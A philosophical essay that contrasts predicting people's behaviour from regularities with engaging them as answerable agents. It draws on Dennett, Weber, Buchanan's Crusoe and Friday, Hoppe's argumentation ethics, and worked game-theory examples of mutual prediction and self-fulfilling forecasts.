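# The Participant's Stance and the Predictive Stance: Can an Agent's Choices Be Understood Through Laws of Behaviour?

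## Two ways to account for someone's choice

People account for what others do in two ways. They find regularities in a person's behaviour and use them to forecast what she will do, much as they forecast the weather, or they treat her as the author of her choice and ask what reasons she had for it. Philosophers, historians and economists have argued since the nineteenth century about whether asking for reasons gives a distinct kind of understanding or is only a convenient way of forecasting.

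A colleague, Anna, leaves a Thursday meeting twenty minutes before it ends. She has left nine of the last ten Thursday meetings at about twenty to four, and on other days she nearly always stays. Anyone with her attendance record could have expected this and can expect the same next week. We can also explain her leaving by saying that her son's school closes at four, that nobody else can fetch him, and that she had already sent written comments on the last agenda item. Her colleagues can discuss these reasons with her. One might point out that the last item is a vote on next year's budget and that written comments do not count as votes. Anna might then sit down again and phone a neighbour, or answer that her son matters more than the budget.

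The attendance record yields a *law of behaviour*, a generalisation that links circumstances to what an agent does and supports predictions of new cases. The facts about the school and the comments give a *reason explanation*, which shows what Anna saw in favour of leaving. Someone who works only from the record takes the *predictive stance* towards her, treating her behaviour as something to forecast from evidence, using whatever regularities work. The colleague who argues about the vote takes the *participant's stance*. He treats Anna as the author of her choice, with reasons he can follow, question and answer. Arguing with her makes sense because she has *answerability*, which means she can give her reasons when asked and change course when someone shows her that they are bad.

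Reasons are useful to the forecaster as well as the participant, and a good deal of confusion comes from that. In the school holidays Anna has nobody to fetch, so anyone who knows her reason will expect her to stay, while a forecaster with ten weeks of attendance figures will get it wrong. With a longer record, he would see the gaps in July and August and correct his forecast.

### Predicting with beliefs and desires

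In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) described several strategies for predicting what a thing will do. In the physical stance, one works out what the thing is made of and what forces act on it, then applies the laws of physics. A cook does this in a small way when she predicts what will happen to a pot on the burner. In the design stance, one assumes that the thing will work as designed, so one can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. In the *intentional stance*, one assumes that the thing is a rational agent. One works out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and which desires, then predicts that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs.

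Ten years earlier, Dennett (1971) had illustrated the strategy in *Intentional Systems* with a chess-playing computer. The best chess programs were already too complex for even their designers to predict moves by following the code, so an opponent did better to work out the most rational move. Dennett thought it didn't matter whether the computer really had beliefs, because the calculation is the same whether we ascribe beliefs to it or call them stored information. He later extended the strategy to clams, thermostats and even lightning, which an electrician had described to him as always wanting to find the best way to ground.

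The intentional stance therefore uses the vocabulary of reasons but is still a form of the predictive stance. A man who thinks "she wants to collect her son, she believes the school closes at four, so she will go by twenty to" cites the same facts Anna would cite. He could do this from behind one-way glass. He need not care whether her reason is a good one, except insofar as people tend to act on good reasons, and her reply is useful to him only if it improves his forecast. The intentional stance is also only one of several ways to predict what people will do. Ghijsen (2021) describes a pluralistic view of everyday psychology on which people predict and explain each other by various methods, only one of which involves ascribing beliefs and desires.

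The two stances differ most clearly when a forecast fails. Suppose Anna has every reason to go, but she stays. The forecaster has made an error, so he revises his model. Perhaps she did not see the clock, cares less about punctuality than he assumed, or is less rational than he thought. A participant can instead conclude that Anna is making a mistake, and tell her so.

Marušić and White (2018), in *How Can Beliefs Wrong?*, find the same difference in how people respond to each other's beliefs. Their example, taken from the philosopher Miranda Fricker, is a scene in the film *The Talented Mr. Ripley*. Marge finds a ring in Ripley's room that she had given to her missing fiancé, and she brings it to the fiancé's father as a sign of foul play. The father attributes her suspicion to female intuition. On their reading, he not only misjudges her reliability but also explains why she holds her belief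 without addressing whether the ring is a sign of foul play. A listener could judge Marge's reliability correctly, believe her for that reason, and still treat her as an instrument with a known error rate.

Their argument for this is about how two people reason together. I do not ordinarily treat my own belief that Ripley is guilty as evidence of his guilt; my evidence is the ring. If I treat your belief as evidence in our joint reasoning, I give it a role it cannot have for you, and the reasoning is no longer shared. So when we reason together, each of us has to treat the other's belief as a claim to accept or answer. This is a good argument about how people relate to one another's beliefs, but it leaves open whether the father, by reasoning with Marge, would have learned anything about her that a sufficiently careful forecaster could not. Marušić and White also allow that it is sometimes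 right to explain a belief away, as when a scientist defends a research programme more because of a career spent on it than because of the evidence.

### Four separate questions

Disputes about the two stances tend to confuse four questions: whether anyone can predict the behaviour, whether causes explain it, whether anyone can understand it, in the sense of seeing what counted in its favour from the agent's point of view, and how others should treat the agent. The answers are related, but a yes to one does not settle the others.

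It is easy to have prediction without causal explanation, or the reverse. The attendance record allows a good forecast of Anna's Thursdays but doesn't show what makes her leave. A forester can trace a fallen branch to rot inside the wood, even if nobody could have seen the rot the day before and predicted the fall.

We can understand a choice without being able to predict it or knowing what caused it. The German sociologist Max Weber observed in *Definition of Sociology* that people often act under conflicting impulses, all of which an observer can understand, and that in many cases only the outcome shows which was stronger. If Anna is torn between the vote and her son, her colleagues will understand either decision but may not know which to expect. An explanation that makes sense can also be wrong about the causes. Weber warned that a person's conscious motives may hide, even from that person,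 what really drives the action, so an honest account of one's own motives doesn't prove what caused it.

How to treat a person or machine is a practical question that facts about prediction do not answer. Dennett called the decision to adopt the intentional stance towards the chess computer pragmatic, and held that it does not depend on whether the machine is conscious or belongs to the community of moral agents. The strategy's success with something therefore does not show that we owe it anything.िসuccessfully predicting a person's behaviour also does not entitle anyone to stop listening to her. Bagnoli (2021), in *The objective stance and the boundary problem*, argues that withdrawing from the participant's stance is itself an act that requires practical reasons. Some of these concern the other person, such as duress or a disorder that puts her conduct outside her control. Others concern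 oneself, as when people stop engaging with competent adults to protect themselves or to gain an advantage over a political opponent. Bagnoli thinks that such a withdrawal may be justified, but that it always deprives the other person of some standing and that duties of respect survive it.

### Understanding and explaining since the nineteenth century

The German historian Johann Gustav Droysen gave the contrast its classic terms in the middle of the nineteenth century, when he held that the method of natural science is to explain (*erklären*) and that of history is to understand (*verstehen*). Wilhelm Dilthey, a philosopher whose work Patton connects with the historical school of Droysen and Ranke, made understanding the basis of all the human sciences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Weber*, his contemporary Wilhelm Windelband instead distinguished nomothetic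 knowledge, which seeks general laws, from idiographic knowledge, which seeks to grasp one particular thing in its particularity. Falkenburg (2022) reconstructs how Dilthey attacked this distinction in the 1890s and Heinrich Rickert then refined it by stressing the place of values in the study of culture. Windelband's distinction differs from the one between explaining and understanding, because a geologist can study a single eruption for its own sake without supposing that the volcano had reasons, and an economist can look for general truths about people, who do have reasons.

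Economists had their own version of the dispute, the "strife over methods" between Carl Menger, who wanted economics to start from general theory, and Gustav Schmoller, who wanted it to start from history. Weber had been close to Schmoller, and in a text that appeared in 1921, a year after his death, he tried to join interpretation and causal explanation, which the others had separated. He defined sociology as interpreting action in order to explain its course and effects causally. An interpretation has to pass two tests. It is adequate on the level of meaning when its parts form a typical and intelligible whole by our usual habits of thought and feeling. It is causally adequate when experience shows some probability that things really happen that way. In Weber's example from arithmetic, we use the norms of calculation to identify the correct solution to a sum, and statistics to find out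 how often people reach it and which errors they typically make.

Weber thought that a regularity without an understandable meaning remains an "incomprehensible statistical probability", even if one can state it with numerical precision, and that the most lucid interpretation is only a plausible hypothesis without evidence of frequency. Gresham's law, that undervalued coins disappear from circulation, passes both tests, because it is clear why people would hold on to coins worth more than their face value and there is statistical evidence that the coins do disappear. Weber was less satisfied with the historian Eduard Meyer's theory that the Greek victories over Persia shaped the whole of Western culture, since it could be checked only against how the Persians behaved in places where they had won. The test of meaning does not apply to cells, because we can observe how they function and generalise,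 but we do not understand them. Weber found its application to animals "highly problematical" and went no further.

Weber's attempt to reconcile the two sides is still the most useful, but it connects only two of the four questions, those about causes and about understanding. His sociologist watches a man chop wood and determines whether he is doing it for a wage, to fuel his own stove or to work off his anger, but does not discuss with him whether the wage is fair. Weber stated explicitly that he was concerned with the meaning the actor attaches to the act, never with an objectively correct meaning.

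The contrast now has an antiquated air, according to Feest's *Historical perspectives on erklären and verstehen*, but it keeps returning. Economics inherited it through Weber, who regarded the laws of pure economic theory as ideal types, descriptions of what people would do if they were strictly rational, made no errors and pursued only economic advantage. A model of rational choice can still be read either as an account of people's reasons or as a device for forecasting what they will do. Philosophers of action debated whether reasons are causes. A. I. Melden argued in 1961 that they cannot be, since a cause must be independent of its effect and an intention is logically bound up with the action it explains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* explains that this argument fails because describing something in terms of its cause does not make the two inseparable. Calling a burn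 a sunburn mentions its cause, but the sun and the burn are still distinct. Donald Davidson's view that the reason which explains an action also causes it has since been widely, though not universally, accepted. The debate on free will turned to how we treat people after P. F. Strawson, in 1962, contrasted the participant stance with an "objective" one, which covers managing and curing people as well as forecasting what they will do.

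### What a reduction would have to show

A *reduction* of one kind of explanation to another shows that the second already provides everything the first provides. What the first describes can still be real. Physicists reduced the temperature of a gas to the motion of its molecules, and gases still have temperatures. A reduction does not require that anyone be able to make the forecasts in practice, so the difficulty of predicting people is a weak objection to it. It is also a weak objection that people cannot help arguing with one another, since an unavoidable habit may add nothing to what we know.

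One claim is that the participant's stance reduces to the intentional stance, so someone who has ascribed the right beliefs and desires to Anna, and predicted her actions from them, has missed nothing. A more ambitious claim is that these beliefs and desires reduce in turn to physical or statistical laws. A philosopher can accept the first claim and reject the second. Dennett's position makes the first claim attractive, because he holds that to have beliefs is simply to be a system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively by taking the intentional stance.

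Many philosophers have hoped to reduce intentional action to bodily movement caused by certain mental states. This definition fits ordinary cases, but it fails for a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope and knows that letting go would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip fails. The right mental states have caused the right movement, yet he did not let go intentionally. Defenders have since added conditions, for instance that the desire must go on guiding the movement while it happens. A reduction of the participant's stance must also survive cases like this, where one description applies and the other does not.

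For Anna, the predictive stance would have to derive from laws and evidence that she stays during the holidays, that the school moved her and a dull agenda did not, what she saw in favour of going, and what she would do on hearing about the vote. None of these is obviously impossible to derive. Even answerability looks like another regularity from outside, since a detailed enough law might state that Anna stays four times in five once she hears of the vote.

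No such law settles whether the vote is a good reason for her to stay, which is what she and her colleague are discussing. A defender of reduction will say, with some support from Weber, that explaining Anna's conduct requires knowing only what she took to be a reason, and that whether it was a good one is a separate question for ethics or for the budget committee. The opponent answers that one cannot understand what she saw in the reason without using one's own sense of what counts in favour of what, and that doing so already involves judging the reason. Both sides can agree that people use their own judgement in this way, but they disagree about whether it supplies anything that more evidence about the agent would not.

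## Crusoe, the chimpanzee and Friday

Robinson Crusoe's island is a simpler setting for the dispute than an office, because Crusoe starts alone and other agents can arrive one at a time. Economists have used him since the late eighteenth century to illustrate how an isolated person chooses, and many then bring in Friday to explain cooperation and trade, as Horwitz recounts. In his 1982 essay *The Related but Distinct "Sciences" of Economics and of Political Economy*, the American economist James Buchanan used the pair to argue that some problems between people are not scientific problems. A variant of the case puts a chimpanzee on the island before Friday lands, which helps to separate the effects of having any company from the effects of having company that can bargain and argue.

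### Alone, with an ape, with another man

The solitary Crusoe of *On Exchange and Its Gains* decides whether to fish, gather coconuts or swim out to the ship, given what he wants and the time and energy each activity takes. Studying the island can improve his decisions. Suppose he catches two fish an hour by hand and could catch six with a net that takes ten hours to make. He gives up twenty fish while making the net, then catches four more an hour with it, so he makes up the loss after five hours of use. He may have any of these numbers wrong, but he does not have to deal with anyone who is reasoning about what he will do. Economists call this *parametric choice*. More knowledge would improve nearly every decision Crusoe makes, but it would not determine whether he prefers another fish or an afternoon in the shade.

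Now a chimpanzee begins to raid his store of coconuts. Crusoe watches it for a few weeks and learns that it comes at dusk, keeps away from smoke and goes wherever the figs are ripe. He can light a fire at the right hour, or follow the animal to fruit he would never have found. It learns about him too. If it discovers that he sleeps at noon and starts coming then, he has to revise his forecast and move the fire. The two may even settle into a pattern in which the ape takes the fallen nuts and leaves the pile alone. But Crusoe cannot propose this pattern, and if the ape breaks it, he has a failed forecast and no ground for complaint. What he still lacks is more knowledge of the ape and better ways of managing it. (How much real chimpanzees understand of what others see and want is a matter for experiment.)

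Crusoe and Friday study each other. Crusoe wants help with his roof and expects to pay two fish for a day's work. Friday has noticed that the rains are close and that Crusoe cannot lift the beams alone, so he asks for five. Crusoe suspects that Friday is counting on his impatience and pretends to be in no hurry. Each is now making a *strategic choice*, a choice against someone who is reasoning about him. Their relation is one of *reciprocity*, because each one's choice depends on what he expects the other to expect. They can also agree on rules, which Crusoe cannot do with a fish or a chimpanzee. Suppose they agree that Friday will fish the north side of the reef and Crusoe the south. If Friday turns up on the south side, Crusoe can ask him why, and Friday might reply that a storm has emptied the north side and that the rule ought to change.

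Buchanan held that the problem Crusoe and Friday face in living together is "not scientific in the standard sense". He added, in a sentence the economist Donald Boudreaux quotes on his blog, that however fast one or both of them advance in science, the problem will remain "one of mutual adjustment to each other". The words "one or both" suggest that he was not denying that someone could have a science of Friday.

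Suppose that only Crusoe acquires a theory that predicts Friday's every reply. He learns that Friday, who holds out for five fish in the morning, will settle for two at dusk, when he is hungry. Crusoe makes his offer at dusk and gets his roof. He has handled Friday much as he handled the chimpanzee, and his own problem is solved. Whether two fish is a fair wage, and whether Friday would accept the bargain if he knew how Crusoe had timed it, are still open questions. Mutual adjustment therefore survives Crusoe's discovery only if we describe the problem as one the two men share.

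Buchanan had moral reasons for describing it that way. In a passage from the same essay, quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day 2625* (2018), he says that natural science exists to provide knowledge and to control natural processes. He complains that most economists want to study people in the same way, which helps the powerful control everyone else. In another passage, which DBx (2017) quotes in *Quotation of the Day 2176*, he insists that economic science should not assist selected agents who want to use it to control others. These are good reasons for Crusoe not to use a perfect theory of Friday on Friday, but they do not show that such a theory is impossible. If each man had a perfect theory of the other, each forecast would have to account for the other man's forecast, which raises a logical problem separate from the moral ones.

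Friday's arrival does not force Crusoe to bargain either. In Defoe's novel, Crusoe makes Friday his servant, even though the two can talk once Friday has learned some English. Brough and Simmons (2023), in *Economics as moral exchange*, point out that Buchanan's conception of economic life as mutually beneficial association rules out slavery from the start. But it does so because of what Buchanan chose to study. Since Friday can argue, Crusoe can take the participant's stance towards him, but he doesn't have to.

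In their foreword to Buchanan's *Moral Science and Moral Order* (2001), the editors compare his two sciences with Strawson's two attitudes. Economics treats people objectively, as parts of the natural environment, while political economy treats them as fellow participants. The editors stress that Buchanan wanted both, and suggest a partial division of labour in which people mostly take the participant's attitude when choosing rules, and the objective attitude suits the analysis of what they do within them. On the island, Crusoe and Friday would argue about who should have the reef and then forecast each other's catches. The editors admit that anyone who has to switch between the two attitudes will still feel a tension. The storm illustrates it, since Friday's presence on the south side is both a move within the rule and an argument for changing it.

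The relation Buchanan had in mind need not be warm, so Crusoe could find Friday tiresome and still take the participant's stance towards him. Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day 2304* (2018) excerpts a 1981 lecture in which Buchanan described a "moral order" where people treat each other as "moral reciprocals" without any shared loyalty to a group. Each person respects the others' equal freedom and is otherwise indifferent to them.

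### Reactive and creative choice

In *The Domain of Subjective Economics*, his chapter in Israel Kirzner's *Method, Process, and Austrian Economics* (1982), Buchanan drew a different distinction, between two kinds of behaviour that occur in the same person. A man walking along a road sees a car coming and jumps aside. The same man, walking barefoot with sore feet, sees some cowhide, imagines shoes, which do not yet exist for him, and makes a pair. Both actions have a purpose and leave him better off. Buchanan thought science might have predicted the jump, because it is a response to a change in the man's surroundings, but that the man had to think up the shoes himself. In a later paper, Buchanan and Viktor Vanberg called the two kinds *reactive* and *creative* choice, and described reactive choice as almost the only subject of orthodox economics.

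Experiments with rats had helped Buchanan separate the predictive part of economics from the rest. The economists John Kagel and Raymond Battalio and their colleagues gave rats two levers, one for food and one for water. The number of presses needed for each reward served as its price, and a daily limit on presses as the rat's income. When the researchers changed the relative prices, the rats generally moved towards whatever had become cheaper, so the researchers could draw demand curves for them. Buchanan concluded that any part of economics that also describes rats is a genuine predictive science. He wrote that people too "conform to laws of behavior" in many aspects of what they do, and that others can predict and control them by changing the constraints they face. He added that such a science is much more useful for predicting the behaviour of the average member of a group than that of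 a particular person.

To illustrate creative choice, Buchanan went back to Adam Smith's hunters. If it takes two days to kill a beaver and one day to kill a deer, a beaver should exchange for two deer. But at that rate nobody has a reason to trade, because a hunter who wants a beaver must spend two days hunting whether he kills it himself or swaps two deer for it. Trade benefits hunters only if specialising makes them more productive, and nobody will specialise until someone has imagined hunters trading and acted to bring it about. Smith attributed trade to a human propensity to barter and remarked that nobody had ever seen two dogs make a deliberate exchange of bones. Buchanan concluded that a science may predict the rate of exchange once there is a market, but cannot predict the act that starts one. Predicting such acts, he argued, would mean knowing the direction of all future exchanges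 in advance.

Buchanan said that an animal could never take the kind of action that produced the shoes. In a note to the same passage, he set aside the use of tools by some primates, saying that he was classifying concepts and not studying animal behaviour. That defends his classification, but it leaves his claim about animals without support. We would have to study apes to learn whether any has ever imagined a tool and then made it, because the distinction between reacting and creating cannot tell us.

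The economist Karen Vaughn replied to Buchanan in the same volume, partly to defend the rats. After each change in prices, the animals experimented for up to three or four days, and nobody could predict what they would do during that time. Different rats also settled on different quantities of food and water. Their behaviour became regular only when they had found an arrangement that suited them and begun to repeat it. On her reading, the experimenters had predicted the results of intelligent search, and the regularity showed that the search was over. People do much the same when they form habits, since they have good reason to think a new solution will probably be worse than one that works.

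She also doubted that there are two kinds of behaviour. Suppose a state taxes hard liquor. Some people buy less of it, some switch to beer, some drive across the state line, some set up illegal stills, and eventually someone finds a legal substitute that the tax does not cover. All of these are responses to a price, and all take some imagination, if only to work out that beer will do. Even the man in front of the car may be reacting less automatically than he seems to. If his career has failed and he wants his family to collect the insurance, he may stay where he is, and if he jumps out of the way, he may have considered staying.

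Vaughn's objections succeed against the sharp division. Buchanan had written that people's choices "cannot be genuine choices and at the same time subject to prediction", but this is in effect a definition of genuine choice, not a finding about it. Vaughn replied that action may be free without being random. Anna's colleagues can predict that she will leave at twenty to four, and their success is no evidence that she didn't choose to.

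She did accept that discovery poses a special problem for the theorist, because nobody can know in advance what people are going to learn. That is a more defensible point than Buchanan's, but it depends on who is predicting. Crusoe could not have forecast his invention of the net in any detail without already having the idea of a net. But a sailor on a passing ship who has used nets all his life might see a hungry man with plenty of vines and a lagoon full of fish, and predict with some confidence that he will be making a net by the end of the month, which would not make Crusoe's invention any less creative.

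Buchanan had a sensible rule for keeping his two domains apart. An economist whose forecast fails must admit that the hypothesis was false and may not rescue it by saying that people exercised genuine choice. Without this rule, no forecast about people could be proved wrong. But the rule also means that a failed forecast is no evidence of creative choice, and it becomes hard to say what would be. We recognise that the shoes were an invention because we can see what problem the man was trying to solve, how he solved it, and that he had no model to copy. Whether anyone predicted the shoes doesn't matter.

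The distinction between reactive and creative choice also differs from the distinction between things and persons. Brough and Simmons pair Buchanan's reactive choice with what the philosopher Martin Buber called the I-It relation, in which I deal with something as an object to use or experience. They pair creative choice with his I-Thou relation, in which I meet another being as a whole and am open to what I cannot foresee. The pairing conveys what Buchanan disliked about treating people as calculating machines. But Crusoe can create while alone on the island, by inventing a net, and Friday can merely react to another person, by accepting a fair offer out of habit. Brough and Simmons observe that the net is not yet the creative trading that interested Buchanan, because it involves no exchange, and they quote his 1964 statement that the distinctively mutual aspects of choice arise only when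 Friday steps onto the island.

### When Friday is a gorilla

In *The Ethics and Economics of Private Property*, the economist and libertarian philosopher Hans-Hermann Hoppe (2004) also uses an ape, but his aim is to prove that private property is the only correct solution to conflicts over scarce things. Crusoe and Friday cannot both stand in the same place, so they can come into conflict even in a Garden of Eden where everything else is abundant. If Friday is a man, the two can argue about who should have the spot. If Friday is a gorilla, either it pushes Crusoe aside or crushes him, or Crusoe tames it, chases it off or kills it. Hoppe calls this "a technical, not a moral" problem. Crusoe has to learn to control the gorilla's movements as he learns to control the inanimate objects around him.

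Hoppe's test is whether Friday can argue, which means being able to pause in what he is doing, step back and say yes or no to something Crusoe has said. Friday's looks are irrelevant, and he needs to have shown the ability only once. Hoppe then argues that anyone who takes part in an argument has already accepted that each party controls his own body and the place where he stands, since otherwise neither could speak for himself. To deny this in an argument would be a performative contradiction, a statement refuted by the act of making it. Hoppe concludes that each person owns his body and whatever he is the first to put to use. This argument for ownership is much weaker than the test. A prisoner can argue perfectly well with his jailer about whether he should be in prison without either of them supposing that the prisoner is free to leave.

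The test does identify something important, since Crusoe cannot owe the gorilla a reply when it has not asked him anything. But Hoppe's conclusion that the whole situation lies outside morality does not follow. An infant cannot argue and never has, and though its parents owe it no justification for its bedtime, they do owe it food and protection. Likewise, if Crusoe burned the gorilla for amusement, its pain would count against what he did, even though it could not put its complaint into words. Anyone who holds that only those who can argue have moral claims needs a reason for the restriction. The fact that moral disputes take place in arguments does not supply one, because people also settle the care of infants through arguments in which the infants take no part.

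Hoppe sometimes says that the parties need only be capable of argument "in principle". The phrase appears in an earlier version of the passage, which the libertarian legal writer Stephan Kinsella has collected with related texts. It might cover infants, since they will learn to argue. If it does, Crusoe can no longer apply the test by watching what Friday does, and Hoppe needs to explain why a capacity that an infant does not yet have should protect it now.

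A creature that cannot argue may still have aims and reasons. The gorilla may want Crusoe's place because it is in the shade. If it moves when the sun comes round and looks for shade elsewhere, the shade explains its behaviour far better than an account of its muscles would. Whether it sees the shade as a reason, as Friday could, is open to dispute. It cannot consider whether Crusoe's sunburn gives him the better claim, but Crusoe will still misunderstand it if he treats it like a rolling boulder.

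In a 2016 lecture, Hoppe extended the idea of the technical problem to human beings. He said that someone who refused on principle ever to justify anything to anyone would no longer count as a person, and that others would treat him as something to tame, drill or train, like an animal or a little child who screams "no" at everything. Kinsella applies the same idea to people who refuse to respect the basic rights of others, and quotes John Locke's remark that one may destroy a murderer as one would a lion or a tiger.

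But refusing to answer is different from being unable to. A man who folds his arms when Crusoe asks why he took the fish has understood the question. Hoppe relies on this difference in a passage from an earlier book that Kinsella also quotes. He writes that people who understand the advantages of cooperation but lack the moral strength to act accordingly are more or less dangerous criminals, and that others must punish them in proportion to their crimes to make them understand what they did wrong. We don't punish gorillas this way, because proportionate punishment makes sense only for someone we still regard as capable of understanding this. So a criminal's contempt for other people's rights cannot by itself turn him into a technical problem.

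One of Kinsella's readers asked what happens when one party does all he can to stop the other from arguing, or treats him as incapable of it. The question is a fair one to put to Crusoe, who has the gun and decides whether to learn Friday's language. A test that requires Friday to have been heard can fail because Crusoe didn't listen.

### Four criteria

Friday differs from the fish in at least four ways, and the story makes it easy to treat them as one.

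*Unpredictability* means that an observer cannot forecast what something will do from the evidence and regularities he has. It is always relative to an observer, as the sailor and the net show. *Purpose* means that behaviour aims at some end and that the agent changes its means when circumstances change. Crusoe and Friday had *reciprocity* when they haggled over the roof, and Anna showed *answerability* when she and her colleague discussed her reasons for leaving.

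| | Unpredictability | Purpose | Reciprocity | Answerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A storm | often | no | no | no |
| An infant of nine months | often | yes | hardly | not yet |
| A trained dog | seldom | yes | doubtful | no |
| A stranger with no shared language | at first | yes | yes | yes, but Crusoe cannot yet draw on it |

The infant has a purpose when it crawls round a chair to get a rattle, and its father may not know what it will want next. But it does not consider what he expects when it chooses the rattle, and he cannot ask it for its reasons. These limits do not reduce what he owes the infant. A being can therefore deserve moral concern without meeting all the criteria for the participant's stance.

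A well-trained sheepdog is more predictable than most people, and it has purposes, since it will find another way round when a wall blocks its path to the flock. It also changes course when the shepherd whistles, which is a little like answerability, except that the whistle does not show the dog that it had a bad reason for going left. The shepherd could use the same whistle to train it to go left again tomorrow, whether or not left was the sensible way. Reciprocity is harder to rule out. A dog that looks round at its owner before it steals a sausage is responding to where he is looking, but we cannot tell from the theft whether it also has a view about what he expects of it.

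The stranger is Friday on his first morning, before he and Crusoe have a word in common. Friday lays a fish on the sand and steps back ten paces. Crusoe guesses that Friday expects something in return, so he puts down a knife and steps back too. Each relies on the other's expectations, so they have reciprocity and even a kind of trade. But Crusoe cannot ask Friday why he wants the knife, or tell him that his reason is a bad one. If Crusoe applied Hoppe's test, he would have no evidence that Friday could pass it, although Friday's own people have been asking him for his reasons all his life. Friday can answer for his choices, but he and Crusoe don't yet share a language in which he could do so.

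Anna is both highly predictable and answerable for her choices, so we can reason with people even when we can predict them well. Reciprocity and answerability are easier to confuse, because both begin when Friday arrives on the island. But two card players can spend an evening taking each other's expectations into account without owing each other a truthful explanation of any bet. Crusoe and Friday could live like that for years, each predicting the other and allowing for the other's predictions about him, without ever asking whether the other's reasons were good.

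## A game in which each player tries to predict the other

Suppose Crusoe and Friday play a guessing game. Each hides a shell in his left or right hand, and they open their hands at the same time. If both chose left, Crusoe takes four coconuts from a common pile, and if both chose right, he takes one. If they chose differently, Friday takes one. This is an unequal version of matching pennies, with Crusoe as the matcher and Friday as the mismatcher.

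| | Friday chooses left | Friday chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Crusoe chooses left | Crusoe 4, Friday 0 | Crusoe 0, Friday 1 |
| Crusoe chooses right | Crusoe 0, Friday 1 | Crusoe 1, Friday 0 |

Each player wants to know what the other is about to do and to hide his own choice. If reciprocity ever makes people impossible to predict, it should do so in this game.

### Parametric and strategic choice

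Crusoe's choice was parametric when he decided whether to make a net, and strategic when he haggled with Friday over the roof. *Game Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses an example to show why strategic choice is harder. A fugitive must cross a river by one of three bridges. The first is safe, the second carries a one in ten chance of death from falling rocks, and the third a one in five chance of death from cobras. If he is alone, he takes the safe bridge. But suppose a pursuer with a gun is on the far bank and will shoot him if she waits at the bridge he picks. She would expect him at the safe bridge, so he has a reason to try the rocky one, which gives her a reason to wait at the rocky one instead. She can follow any argument that singles out one bridge for him, and wait at that bridge.

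The cobras also have habits, but they do not change them because the fugitive is studying them, and nor do most of the people we deal with. Spohn (1982), in *How to Make Sense of Game Theory*, observed that in our daily routines we treat others much like traffic or the weather, as reliable automata about which we have definite expectations. He thought game theory begins when we take them seriously as persons. By this he meant working out their aims and beliefs on the assumption that they act rationally, which is Dennett's intentional stance.

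Reasoning about what the other person is thinking sometimes makes prediction easier. *The evolution of strategic thinking* (Morton 2000) describes a game in which a woman chooses between an adventurous and a defensive act, and a man chooses between a friendly and an unfriendly one. If he is friendly, she gets 10 from adventure and 6 from defence. If he is unfriendly, she loses 100 from adventure and gets nothing from defence. If she gives each of his acts an even chance, adventure averages a loss of 45 and defence a gain of 3, so she plays safe. But he does better by being friendly whatever she does, since he gets 10 instead of 5 if she is adventurous and 2 instead of 0 if she is defensive. She can therefore expect him to be friendly even if she has never seen him play. She needs to be fairly sure that he will see this, because with these payoffs defence becomes the better choice once the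 chance that he makes a mistake exceeds one in 26.

### Working out the equilibrium

Friday has no hand that is best whatever Crusoe does, so Crusoe cannot predict his choice by looking for one. Suppose Friday chooses left with probability *q*. Crusoe then averages 4*q* coconuts a round from choosing left and 1 − *q* from choosing right. These are equal only when *q* is one fifth, and Crusoe then has no preference for Friday to exploit. If Friday chooses left more often, Crusoe should always choose left, and Friday should then stop choosing it. If Friday chooses left less often, Crusoe should always choose right, and Friday should then switch to left.

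Crusoe's mixture follows in the same way. If he chooses left with probability *p*, Friday averages 1 − *p* coconuts from choosing left and *p* from choosing right, which are equal when *p* is one half. The two mixtures are the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of choices in which neither player can gain by changing only his own choice. Crusoe then averages 0.8 coconuts a round and Friday 0.5.

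Each man's mixture has to make the other indifferent between left and right, so it depends on the other's payoffs. This is why Crusoe chooses left only half the time, even though matching there earns him four coconuts, while Friday, who earns the same from either kind of mismatch, chooses left only one time in five. If Crusoe's prize for matching on the left rises from four coconuts to nine, Crusoe still chooses left half the time, but Friday now chooses it only one time in ten. Similarly, if the pursuer at the river cares only whether the fugitive dies, the fugitive should use the cobra bridge most often, about 37 times in 100, and the safe bridge least, about 30 times. He then has roughly a 60 per cent chance of surviving wherever she waits.

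Friday is not especially hard to predict in equilibrium. A bystander who bets every round that Friday will choose right wins four bets in five, though he cannot tell in advance which rounds he will lose. Crusoe could win the same bets, but he gains no advantage in the game by always choosing right, because the rarer rounds when Friday chooses left are worth four times as much to him.

### When the opponent learns the law

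Suppose Crusoe chooses left at random seven times in ten. This is a law of behaviour, and Friday can discover it by counting. He then chooses right every time and averages 0.7 coconuts a round instead of 0.5, while Crusoe's average falls to 0.3. Crusoe looks for the cause and discovers the law that Friday always chooses right. He starts choosing right himself and earns a coconut every round. This breaks the law about Crusoe, and the law about Friday won't last either, because Friday now earns nothing and has good reason to switch to left.

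Crusoe's law failed because he learned that someone was using it and he could do better by breaking it. Both conditions matter. Anna's colleagues can tell her that she always leaves Thursday meetings at twenty to four, and she will still leave then because she gains nothing by surprising them. Crusoe and Friday could also hear the equilibrium frequencies every evening, and neither would gain a reason to depart from his own. Friday has no positive reason to keep to one in five, because he earns 0.5 whatever he does while Crusoe chooses each hand half the time. But if Friday strays for long, Crusoe can exploit it.

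Predicting each separate move is harder, and at most one player can have a perfect theory of the other and act on it. If Crusoe always foresaw Friday's hand, he would choose the same one, and their hands would always match. If Friday always foresaw Crusoe's, he would choose the other one, and their hands would never match. The argument applies equally to two machines, one built to copy the other and the other built to differ from it, so it doesn't depend on free will or on anything special about persons.

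### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

Many social scientists have worried that public forecasts about people must go wrong because people react to them. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a forecaster can take the reaction into account. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) presents their argument. Let the number *P* be the published forecast and *R*(*P*) the outcome after people hear it. The forecast is correct if *R*(*P*) = *P*. Mathematicians call such a *P* a fixed point, and one must exist if *R* is continuous and bounded.

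Suppose people expect a candidate to receive 48 per cent of the vote. Because the race looks close, her supporters turn out and she would get 60. Each point added to people's expectation makes some supporters overconfident, so they stay at home and she loses half a point. If voters believe whatever figure *P* the pollster publishes, the result is *R*(*P*) = 84 − *P*/2. Publishing 60, which would have been correct if kept private, produces a result of 54. Publishing 54 produces 57. A published forecast of 56 is correct, because it produces a result of 56.

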